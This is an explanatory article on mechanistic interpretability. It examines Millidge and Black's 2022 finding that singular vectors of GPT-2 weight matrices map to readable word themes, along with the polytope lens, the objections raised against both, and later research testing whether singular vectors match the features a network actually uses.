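# Beren Millidge's interpretability posts at Conjecture: singular vectors of transformer weights and the polytope lens

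## What were the two posts trying to find out?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. Nobody writes those steps in advance. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right, and the finished weights have no labels explaining what they do. Researchers therefore have to choose which units to use when describing the network. A biologist can start from cells and a programmer from functions and variables, but the corresponding unit for a neural network is not obvious.

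In autumn 2022 researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published two posts on this question, and Beren Millidge co-wrote both. The earlier one, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), appeared on 23 September, and a preprint version followed in November. Many networks divide the space of their internal states into flat-sided cells, called polytopes, and apply one fixed rule inside each. The post proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the unit that carries meaning.

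Millidge and Sid Black wrote the later post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, which Conjecture's *Latest Articles* page dates to 28 November 2022. Their unit of analysis was the direction, a fixed combination of neurons. They extracted directions from the weights of the language model GPT-2 using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra method, and found that many of them correspond to recognisable groups of words.

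These answers are hard to reconcile. If the meaning of a direction changes from region to region, then a fixed list of directions read off the weights should miss something. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the SVD post. One of the authors conceded that the SVD work assumes a purely linear picture and doesn't fit the polytope framework, and added that the team was trying several perspectives without being committed to any.

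### Conjecture and the authors

Conjecture (2022) introduced itself that April as a for-profit start-up working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it with venture capital, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective that builds open language models. Chin's *Conjecture (org)* lists "scalable mechanistic interpretability" among the company's first research directions, along with new ways of reasoning about language models and the history and philosophy of alignment.

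In a retrospective dated five days before the SVD post, Conjecture (2022) wrote that the polytope framework had no clear implications for how to interpret networks better, called its current practical utility "negligible", and regretted the months spent polishing it. Conjecture also promised quicker and rougher posts. It published a post on LayerNorm (explained below) three days after the SVD post, and an interim report on sparse autoencoders, another way of searching for directions, on 13 December. By February 2023 Conjecture had a new main research direction, Cognitive Emulation, which aims to build systems whose behaviour people can bound in advance.

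Millidge, who posts on the forums as beren, contributed much more to the SVD post than to the polytope paper. Black and Lee Sharkey share first authorship of the polytope paper, and Millidge is ninth of its eleven authors. A reply in the comments under the SVD post, evidently written by Black, describes the technique as "mostly Beren's work".

### How a GPT-2-style transformer works

The SVD post covers only GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The polytope paper uses both GPT-2 and an image classifier.

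GPT-2 continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At each position, it scores every token in the vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and a final function converts them into probabilities.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector. The embedding matrix holds one vector for every vocabulary item (1,024 numbers long in GPT-2-medium, the version Millidge and Black studied most), and the model looks up the right one and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. From then on it carries one running vector per token, the residual stream. GPT-2-medium has 24 blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and each layer adds its output to the stream:

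$$\hat{x}_l = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x_{l-1})), \qquad x_l = \hat{x}_l + \mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{x}_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream after block $l$ and LN is LayerNorm. Each layer can only add to the stream, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last block, the model applies one more LayerNorm and multiplies by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. GPT-2 uses the same matrix, transposed, for embedding and unembedding, so a token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's embedding.

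Attention layers move information between tokens. Each one in GPT-2-medium contains 16 heads, and a head does two jobs that can be studied apart. One is to work out, for each token, how much weight $A_{ij}$ to give to itself and to every earlier token. The other concerns what the head carries across. Its value matrix shrinks the attended token's vector from 1,024 numbers to 64, and its output matrix expands those 64 back to 1,024. No nonlinear step comes between the two, so they multiply together into a single OV matrix, and the head's contribution at token $i$ is

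$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j)$$

The OV matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers on the way. Leaving out constant bias terms, a head can therefore add to the stream in at most 64 independent directions.

An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, the plain feed-forward kind of network) processes each token separately:

$$\mathrm{mlp}(x) = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

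In GPT-2-medium this layer has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has one row of $W_{in}$ and one column of $W_{out}$. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its row, adds a bias, applies the activation function $f$, and adds its column, scaled by the result, to the stream. The simplest common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a similar function that curves smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a corner. The difference matters for the polytope paper because that corner produces the sharp boundaries between polytopes. Black and colleagues say their arguments carry over to GELU, with "soft" polytopes in place of hard ones.

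LayerNorm rescales the stream before each layer takes it in. The polytope co-author who posts as CRG writes out the formula, in which scale and shift are learned vectors:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)} \cdot \mathrm{scale} + \mathrm{shift}$$

Doubling every number in $x$ also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. The length of the stream vector therefore has almost no effect on the next layer's input.

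### Why single neurons disappointed

The neuron was the natural first guess for a unit of analysis. For about a century, neuroscientists assumed they could understand a brain by finding out what each cell responds to. This approach helped them find cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Artificial neurons are sometimes just as easy to interpret.

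There is also a theoretical reason to hope for this. In a linear network the choice of axes is arbitrary, since one could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same outputs. An activation function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. Training might therefore produce features (properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "about fire") that line up with those axes. Researchers call this the privileged basis hypothesis. It gives no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because no such function acts there.

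The usual way to find out what a neuron does is to run a large dataset through the network, collect the inputs that activate the neuron most, and look for a common theme. Often there are several themes. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1, a widely studied image classifier, that responds to dog noses and to metal poles, and perhaps to boats. In GPT-2-medium they show one that responds to commas in lists, to belittling adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Responding to several things in this way is called polysemanticity, and a unit that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

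A polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of analysis because someone who sees it fire cannot tell whether it is responding to the nose or the pole. Inspecting a unit's top examples can also mislead. Black and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which units whose strongest examples suggested one simple concept turned out to encode something far more complex. That warning applies to any method that judges a unit by the top of a ranked list, including the SVD post's use of top tokens.

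### Superposition and features as directions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons in 2022 was that networks spread each feature over many neurons. On the features-as-directions view, every feature $i$ has its own direction $f_i$ in the space of a layer's activations, and the layer's state is a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i ,$$

where $a_i$ says how strongly the feature is present. To measure feature $j$, take the dot product of $x$ with $f_j$. If all directions are at right angles and have length 1, this returns $a_j$ exactly. But a space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs to keep track of many more things than that.

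Superposition gets around the limit by storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the features interfere with each other, because the dot product with $f_j$ now also includes a small contribution from every other feature present.

A two-dimensional example shows how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in the plane, each represent one feature. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring each feature by taking the dot product with its arrow gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so any one of the three features can be recovered without error when it occurs alone. If the first two features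 occur together, the measurements are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so after the ReLU both features remain at half strength. Superposition works when few features are present at once and gets less accurate as more occur together.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had argued earlier in 2022 that networks use this trick, and that the activation threshold silences interference too weak to cross it. Black and colleagues illustrate the idea with two polysemantic neurons. One represents cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and the other represents dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a car neuron in a later layer gets support from both and can cross its threshold, while later neurons for clocks or dumbbells get support from only one and stay off.

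Treating features as directions had produced real successes. Researchers using dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for finding the main axes of variation in data, had often found directions that encode a single feature, and one group had reverse-engineered some circuits of an image network well enough to rebuild them by hand. Black and colleagues accept these results but object that, on this view, a vector's length should express only how strongly a feature is present, whereas in a nonlinear network length can also change how later layers respond. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −3 and its dot product with the incoming vector is 2. The sum is −1, so the neuron is off. Doubling the vector raises the sum to 1, which turns the neuron on, and the layers after it receive a vector pointing in a different direction. (This would not happen without biases, because doubling the input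 of a ReLU would only double its output.) When the team scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the image network changed its answer to cheetah.

The polytope lens post notes that a cheetah is still a big cat, and takes the near miss as a sign that the directions view is roughly sensible. It aims to amend that view by specifying the range over which a direction keeps its meaning.

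Millidge and Black thought directions should work better in transformers than in image networks, so transformers might need the amendment less. Their reason was that transformer layers only add to the residual stream and, LayerNorm aside, the matrices that connect the layers to it are linear. The nonlinear steps are inside the layers, separated from the residual stream by those matrices.

### Reading vectors as words: the logit lens

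Even if directions are the right unit, one still has to find out what a given direction means, and a list of 1,024 numbers doesn't show that by itself. For this, the SVD post borrows from the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The residual stream has the same width after every block, so the unembedding matrix, built for the final vector, can also be applied to every earlier one. For example, one can multiply the stream after block 10 by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. The list gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it had to stop there. Repeating this after each block shows where the right answer first ranks highest.

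The method works only to the extent that the middle layers encode words the same way the last layer does. Training puts no real pressure on the model to do this, as one of the SVD post's authors conceded in the comments, but in GPT-2 the encodings seem to match fairly well anyway.

Weights can also be multiplied by the unembedding matrix. A neuron's column of $W_{out}$ is the vector of 1,024 numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream, so multiplying it by this matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes, without running the model on any text. Other researchers had already done this and published examples of neurons that promoted clearly related words. Millidge and Black tried the published code and were unconvinced, because the examples were hand-picked and most neurons promoted a jumble of unrelated tokens. They kept the projection to tokens but looked for better vectors to project.

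## What do the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights show?

The vectors Millidge and Black chose to project come from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$M = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $s_i$, the singular value. The directions all have length 1, the $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. Applying the matrix to a vector makes the roles clearer:

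$$Mx = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

The matrix measures how much of $v_i$ is present in $x$, multiplies that amount by $s_i$, and outputs that much of $u_i$. So $v_i$ is the direction the matrix reads and $u_i$ is the direction it writes. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the sum of the first few is the best approximation of the matrix possible with that many terms. *six and a half intuitions for svd*, an explainer on LessWrong, compares each term to an MLP neuron, which also has one input direction and one output direction. Unlike neurons, the terms have no activation function between reading and writing, and their input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are their output directions.

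A two-dimensional case is small enough to check by hand. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and the matching directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. (Here each $u_i$ equals its $v_i$ because the matrix is symmetric. In GPT-2 they differ.) Now imagine a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of five tokens. The dot product of each token's vector with each direction gives these scores:

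| Token | Vector | Score on (1, 1)/√2 | Score on (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| flame | (1, 0.8) | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| the | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| frost | (−0.8, −1) | −1.27 | 0.14 |
| ice | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 0 |

The first direction has heat words at the top and cold words at the bottom. Which end is on top is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both singular vectors gives the same matrix, $(-u_i)(-v_i)^{\top} = u_i v_i^{\top}$, and a program may return either version. Reading only the highest-scoring tokens misses half of what the direction encodes, so Millidge and Black looked at both ends.

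### From weights to words

The method starts by computing the SVD of a weight matrix from GPT-2. Each term of the SVD has one singular vector in the residual stream: $v_i$ for $W_{in}$, which reads from the stream, and $u_i$ for $W_{out}$, which writes to it. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token, and the researcher then looks for a theme in the ten or twenty highest-scoring tokens.

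An OV matrix both reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so either set of its singular vectors could be projected onto the vocabulary. Millidge and Black use the rows of a matrix they call V, but their formulas switch between conventions, so those rows could be either the directions the head reads or the ones it writes. If vectors multiply the matrix from the left, as in the main earlier paper on projecting GPT-2's weights, the rows of V are the directions the head writes.

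There is a good argument for why the projection should mean something in the case of written vectors. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, considered an MLP layer that adds a vector $c$, scaled by a coefficient $m$, to a stream vector $x$. If the model decoded its prediction at that point, the probability of a token $t$ with embedding $e_t$ would be

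$$p(t) \propto \exp(e_t \cdot x)\,\exp(m\, e_t \cdot c)$$

The input text affects $m$, but $e_t \cdot c$ depends only on the weights. Sorting the whole vocabulary by $e_t \cdot c$ ranks tokens by how much $c$ promotes them. The formula leaves out LayerNorm and the effects of later layers.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) make a parallel argument in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* for vectors that a layer reads. To learn what such a vector responds to, one can take its dot product with every token's embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this is the same as multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix.

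Both papers built on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectured that a neuron's row of $W_{in}$ detects a pattern in the text and its column of $W_{out}$ represents the tokens likely to come next. Dar and colleagues extended the projection to every weight matrix. Judging by their description, this seems to be the work whose headline results Millidge and Black called "cherrypicked". The charge is partly fair, although the paper is open about the selection. Its MLP examples are drawn at random from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output vectors share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens.

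Geva and colleagues, however, had already drawn ten neurons at random from each layer of the smallest GPT-2 and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. The students tied only 37% of the top tokens to some concept, but that was more than double the 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. Some later work is more favorable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that individual neurons often promote related words such as "press", "news" and "media".

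The SVD has a clearer advantage for attention heads. Dar and colleagues had split each head's OV matrix into 64 terms, one for each of the 64 numbers that pass through the head. Those 64 coordinates are arbitrary, like the axes of any purely linear network. The SVD doesn't depend on them, because it uses only the product of the value and output matrices. This independence is a drawback in an MLP layer, where the neurons' axes are special but the SVD of $W_{in}$ doesn't take them into account.

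### Themes, opposites and failures

Most of the examples come from GPT-2-medium, and the clearest are in the late layers. Head 10 of layer 22 seems to deal with written culture. Its second singular vector promotes words about writing, its third and fourth promote words about recording, its fifth and sixth promote words about journals, newspapers and reading, and its seventh promotes words about social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 in the same layer covers countries, cities and other places, though one of its directions is for computer operating systems. In layer 19, head 5 has separate directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Millidge and Black concluded that a head typically handles one broad subject and that each singular vector covers part of it.

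The vectors of head 3 in layer 22, by contrast, have clear themes with no obvious connection: cold, rain, killing and the undead, dogs and other animals. One vector has fire words at one end and ice words at the other, as in the toy example. The authors suggest that opposites can share a direction with little interference because both are rarely relevant at the same point in a text. More often, the two ends of a vector hold different aspects of one subject.

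The first singular vector is usually uninformative. It tends to promote the most common words at one end and the rarest at the other. In head 3, the rare tokens included "GoldMagikarp", which a commenter later recognised as one of the odd tokens made known by the "SolidGoldMagikarp" discovery.

MLP layers look different from heads. A single $W_{in}$ matrix covers many unrelated subjects, with one vector for politics and the next for online business, for example. The vectors in heads often start to degrade after about the 30th, whereas some in MLP layers remain readable past the 50th. By about the 100th, most MLP vectors are no longer readable. In GPT-2-medium, $W_{out}$ seemed somewhat less readable than $W_{in}$, and the authors could not identify why.

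The method works less well on several parts of the model. Head 2 of layer 22 gives some punctuation patterns and a lot of noise. The vectors get steadily harder to interpret towards the input, and by about layer 5 most have no recognisable theme. The themes that remain are often grammatical or typographical, such as adverbs in "-ly", pronouns, numbers and fragments of words.

Early layers might really do less with meaning, or the unembedding matrix might simply be the wrong dictionary for them. A later test supports the second explanation, at least in part. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, added written directions to the stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting change in the logits with the token projection. For MLP outputs the rank correlation was near zero in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last. (They took the SVD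 of blocks of columns instead of whole matrices.)

The method also failed on the QK matrices, which combine a head's query and key weights and determine how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. Millidge and Black attribute this to what these matrices do. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever token followed it, so its weights needn't favour any particular subject. Dar and colleagues had projected QK matrices into scores for pairs of tokens, which seems better suited to a matrix that compares tokens.

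As a control, Millidge and Black ran the procedure on matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes, so they were probably not seeing patterns in noise. The control is little evidence on whether singular vectors are easier to interpret than neurons. That comparison would require labeling neurons by the same rules, and Millidge and Black give no such count. Geva and colleagues did find patterns in 16% of random vectors, probably because their study needed only four related tokens out of 30 to count a pattern.

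### How many directions are interpretable?

The main figure the post reports is that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks are highly interpretable. An MLP matrix in GPT-2-medium has 1,024 singular vectors, so the top 50 are the strongest 5%. The two labelling exercises behind the quantitative claims stopped before the 50th vector.

For the first exercise, the authors labelled the top 40 directions of $W_{in}$ in each of GPT-2-medium's 24 layers, 960 in all, in about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. (This range refers to tokens within a direction, unlike the identical headline figure.) They rejected directions that mixed two clear themes, and usually rejected doubtful ones. These were all judgement calls, made at nearly three directions a minute. Geva and colleagues' annotators needed eight and a half minutes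 per vector, though they also had to describe and classify every pattern they found.

The hand labels show interpretability rising almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, the first vector is usually meaningless, the next ones are the most interpretable, and interpretability then declines.

Labelling every head by hand would have taken about 100 hours for GPT-2-medium and 330 for GPT-2-XL. Millidge and Black therefore had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, about 4,300 directions. The prompt, framed as a verbal aptitude test, gave GPT-3 fifteen tokens and asked it to state what most of them had in common or answer that they shared no meaning. A separate "verifier" prompt then asked GPT-3 whether the proposed theme fitted the list, and a direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both stages.

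GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. It gave themes to obvious noise when there were too many positive examples, and rejected everything when there were too many negative ones. If an example was about fire, it tended to find fire everywhere. The authors had no correct answers to check against, so they spot-checked cases they knew, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. They thought the procedure was still biased towards finding meaning.

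By this measure, the interpretable share rises from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones in all three models, which agrees with the hand labels. But the two methods disagree about how interpretability varies with rank. GPT-3 labelled about 70–80% of directions interpretable at every position from the first to the thirtieth, with no arch. Millidge and Black call this disagreement "a major inconsistency".

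The prompt may explain part of the difference between the automated labeller and the human ones. Its first worked example is a list of very common words and punctuation marks, including "the", "and" and "a", with the answer that most of these words are prepositions. This encourages the labeller to accept the kind of list that the first singular vector tends to produce and that the human labellers rejected. The rise with depth appears in both exercises, so it is more reliable than the exact percentages, which depend a good deal on the labeller and the instructions.

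### Finding a direction and deleting it

Millidge and Black tried two uses for the labelled directions, one of which is search. A user types a few words, and the method turns them into a vector in the residual stream and computes its cosine similarity with every singular vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Dar and colleagues had already done something similar for neurons. They averaged the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked neurons by their dot product with the average.

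Querying with fire words returns the fire direction in layer 22, along with directions for ice and rain, which have strongly negative similarities. The authors set the similarity threshold at 0.15. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so 0.15 is well outside what chance would produce if embeddings were spread evenly.

When Millidge and Black took the top tokens of a singular vector and used them as the query, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original vector, and they didn't know why. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, which suggests that a list of top tokens can clearly describe a direction and still leave most of it out.

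The other use is editing. Because the SVD is a sum, deleting a direction means subtracting its term:

$$M' = M - s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In the toy example, subtracting the first term leaves a matrix that sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to zero, so it no longer responds to "fire" or "ice". The subtraction always removes both ends of a direction, even if the editor meant to remove only one. It needs no training, whereas ROME, an earlier method for editing language models, runs an optimisation to find each change.

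To test the edit, the authors gave GPT-2-medium a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" as the next word, then deleted singular vectors from head 3 of layer 22 one at a time. Deleting the fire vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting the others, and deleting a vector for ice raised it. The label therefore predicted how the edit would affect the model's output, which is better evidence for the label than a coherent word list.

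The effect was rarely large enough to change the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black think many heads and MLP layers do similar work, so the rest can make up for one missing direction. Bigger interventions can have visible effects. Geva and colleagues, for example, almost halved the toxicity of GPT-2's output by strengthening ten neurons' vectors. A commenter on the SVD post proposed a harsher test, which was to delete every interpretable direction, or every uninterpretable one, and see what the model could still do. Millidge and Black had not tried this and suspected it would scramble the network.

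### Reading weights without running the model

Millidge and Black compare their approach to static analysis, in which programmers check source code without executing it. A study of activations can always miss the input that matters, because there are endless texts one could feed a model, whereas its weights are fixed. Reading the weights also requires no dataset or stored activations. They suggest it could become a first check for harmful behaviour before anyone runs the model. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 ICML paper, applies the SVD to MLP weights as a fast alternative to training sparse autoencoders. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a public reimplementation of the original analysis, warns that numerical instability changes the vectors from one device to another and that the library's default settings reproduce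 the post poorly.

Millidge and Black also acknowledge that weights show which transformations a model could apply to an input, but not which ones it applies to a particular sentence. Studying weights may reveal average behaviour but miss the extremes, which they think could matter most for alignment. They planned to return to data next and search for the texts whose activations most closely match each singular vector.

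## Are singular vectors the directions a network actually uses?

A word list can be easy to read even if the direction behind it is not one the network uses as a unit. Suppose a layer writes a dog feature along (1, 0) and a wolf feature along (0.8, 0.6), two unit vectors about 37 degrees apart, and that perpendicular inputs trigger them. The layer's weight matrix then has the two features as its columns:

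$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest direction the layer writes, with a singular value of 1.34, lies exactly halfway between the two features. The other, with a singular value of 0.45, runs along the difference between them. The layer has no feature in the halfway direction, but projecting that direction onto the vocabulary would probably give a tidy list of canine words, and a labeller would accept the direction as a feature.

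Millidge and Black claimed that singular vectors are readable. They also concluded that training aligns the main directions of each weight matrix with meaningful directions in the residual stream. Most of the objections in the comments and most of the later research concern this second, stronger claim.

### Objections in the comments

One reader pointed out that the weights don't always determine the singular vectors. If two singular values are equal, the matrix fixes only the plane that their vectors span, and any rotation within that plane gives an equally valid SVD. If the values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can turn the vectors a long way. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1.00 has its singular vectors along the axes. Putting 0.02 in both off-diagonal places turns them by an angle θ, where

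$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.02}{1.01 - 1.00} = 4,$$

so θ is about 38 degrees.

The reader had reason to worry, because the post's plot of one OV matrix seemed to show dozens of singular values of almost the same size. One author replied that the plot was misleading. It included the values after the 64th, which are almost zero, and on a logarithmic scale the drop to them made the earlier values look nearly equal. A corrected plot showed a roughly exponential decline to about 0.6, and the author thought no neighbouring values were close enough to cause the problem.

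That reply works better for attention heads than for MLP layers. If 64 singular values fall steadily from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4.5% smaller than the one before. If 1,024 values cover the same range, each is less than 0.3% smaller. The strongest MLP vectors probably have wider gaps between their singular values, but the lower-ranked ones could easily be mixtures. The TransformerLens warning that results differ between devices is consistent with this.

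Superposition is a harder problem for the method. The SVD returns at most as many directions as the matrix's rank, all at right angles. One commenter gave the example of a model that stores 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, where the SVD could return at most 768 directions. The authors agreed that it cannot recover a full set of overlapping features, but hoped it would still find useful averages where the network stores related features close together, as in the dog and wolf example. They also noted that each weight matrix they decomposed may act on far fewer features than the residual stream holds. But they conceded that the network might compute with directions that combine several singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out.

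Another reader suggested sparse coding, which looks for more directions than there are dimensions and describes each activation vector using only a few of them. The team was already working on this. Fifteen days after the SVD post, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge published Conjecture's interim report on sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such directions from activations. The method could recover the features they had built into artificial data. Sharkey co-wrote a 2023 paper that applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and the autoencoders became a standard tool.

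Sharkey later returned to weights, proposing parameter decomposition with Braun and others in 2025. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains the components so that each input needs only a few. They need not be perpendicular, so the method avoids the restriction that the dog and wolf example illustrates.

Readable themes can also come from simple statistics. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, starts from a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document. If "oven" and "flour" tend to occur in the same documents, their rows are similar, and the SVD of the table groups them in one direction. The commenter who raised this suggested that readable vectors might be poor evidence of semantic processing, or that much of what people call semantic processing might be simple word association, but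 drew no firm conclusion.

Another commenter observed that the first few principal directions of the token embeddings are readable too. The embeddings are in place before any layer computes anything, so a layer's singular vectors could be readable because of structure already in the embeddings. Millidge and Black's control, a matrix of random numbers, cannot rule this out. A better control would be to test whether a layer's vectors are more coherent than directions already prominent in the embedding matrix.

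One reader suggested a less disruptive test than the mass deletion described earlier to see whether the model depends on the vectors. The experimenter would find every written direction related to fire and remove only its direct contribution to the logits, leaving the input to later layers unchanged, and then measure how often the model still predicts "fire" where that is the right word. One author liked the idea and said the team would work along those lines.

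### Are singular vectors easier to read than neurons?

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares singular vectors with neurons, which the SVD post did not do. The tuned lens refines the logit lens by first applying a learned, layer-specific transformation to the vector.

The paper also introduces an automatic readability score. It takes the top tokens for a vector, converts each into a word embedding from a separate pretrained model, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. A list of related words gets a high score. As a baseline, the experiment shuffles the entries of each weight matrix and repeats the procedure. These are the average scores for Pythia-125M, a small open language model, using the ordinary logit lens:

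| Vectors | Trained weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| OV right singular vectors | 0.1164 | 0.0695 |
| $W_{in}$ singular vectors | 0.0745 | 0.0689 |
| $W_{in}$ neurons | 0.0864 | 0.0689 |
| $W_{out}$ singular vectors | 0.0728 | 0.0691 |
| $W_{out}$ neurons | 0.0796 | 0.0688 |

In both MLP matrices, the neurons exceed the baseline by about three times as much as the singular vectors do, the opposite of what Millidge and Black expected. The singular vectors of attention heads look better, but most are still no more readable than random vectors, and a minority with high scores raises the average.

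This falls short of a refutation for several reasons. The 2022 estimate of 70–80% covered only the top 50 vectors in late layers, and the paper doesn't score those separately, so they could be the readable minority. The automatic score sometimes misses grammatical themes. Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which weakens the case for projecting the vectors that a layer reads. Finally, the paper reports the same trained-weight scores for QK and OV matrices to four decimal places, which looks like an error, so the attention figures need checking.

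The same appendix tests whether a neuron's top tokens predict the effect of switching it off. The test switched off the MLP neurons whose top tokens a toxicity classifier rated worst. With 20 neurons off, toxic continuations from OPT-125M, another small model, fell from 50% to 43%. There was no significant change in GPT-2-medium and three other models. Although the test used neurons, the same could be true of singular vectors. A model may not depend on a vector to produce toxic text, even if the vector's word list is obviously toxic.

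### When should singular vectors match features?

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) works out conditions under which the stronger claim should hold. The paper studies QK matrices, where the SVD post had little success, so its results support the general idea more than they support the 2022 word lists.

A head scores a pair of tokens by putting both vectors through its QK matrix. If $r$ is the token doing the attending and $s$ the token it might attend to, the SVD splits the score into

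$$r^{\top} W_{QK}\, s = \sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot s),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value. Each term checks $r$ for one direction and $s$ for another, and is large only if both are present. If singular vectors match features, each term tests for one pair of features.

Franco and colleagues built a toy model in which the true features are visible. It stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and learns to recover them, while an attention head learns to attend whenever one chosen feature appears in $r$ and another in $s$. After training, the head's top singular vectors pointed along those two features. Training had also changed the features' directions, making the chosen pair perpendicular to all the others. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs, and all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors.

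Their main theorem covers a single pair. If $x_1$ is the feature to detect in $r$, the trained head's left singular vector is proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad \text{where } \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

When the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the match is exact. The three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart, used earlier to illustrate superposition, meet this condition. A singular vector can therefore match one feature exactly even when the features overlap.

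With uneven features the vector tilts. If the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector for detecting (1, 0) is proportional to (1.64, −0.48), about 16 degrees off. The tilt reduces the head's response to the third feature, which overlaps with the one it should detect. (The proof writes this form into the target that the head learns, as a linear stand-in for "attend if both features are present", so the toy experiments are the stronger evidence.)

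If a measure of the features' unevenness stays below about 0.2, a further theorem guarantees that they approximately align with the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure for GPT-2, using directions from sparse autoencoders as a substitute for its unknown features, and got values between 10 and 55. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover GPT-2. When they made the toy model's features about as uneven, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is far better than chance, but a cosine of 0.75 still means an angle of about 41 degrees.

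When the toy model's head had five dimensions and too many pairs to represent separately (up to ten), it kept a separate singular vector for each of the most important pairs. It put all the rest on the one with the smallest singular value, so it couldn't tell them apart. This partly answers the objection about superposition, because the SVD can still find the features that matter most to a head.

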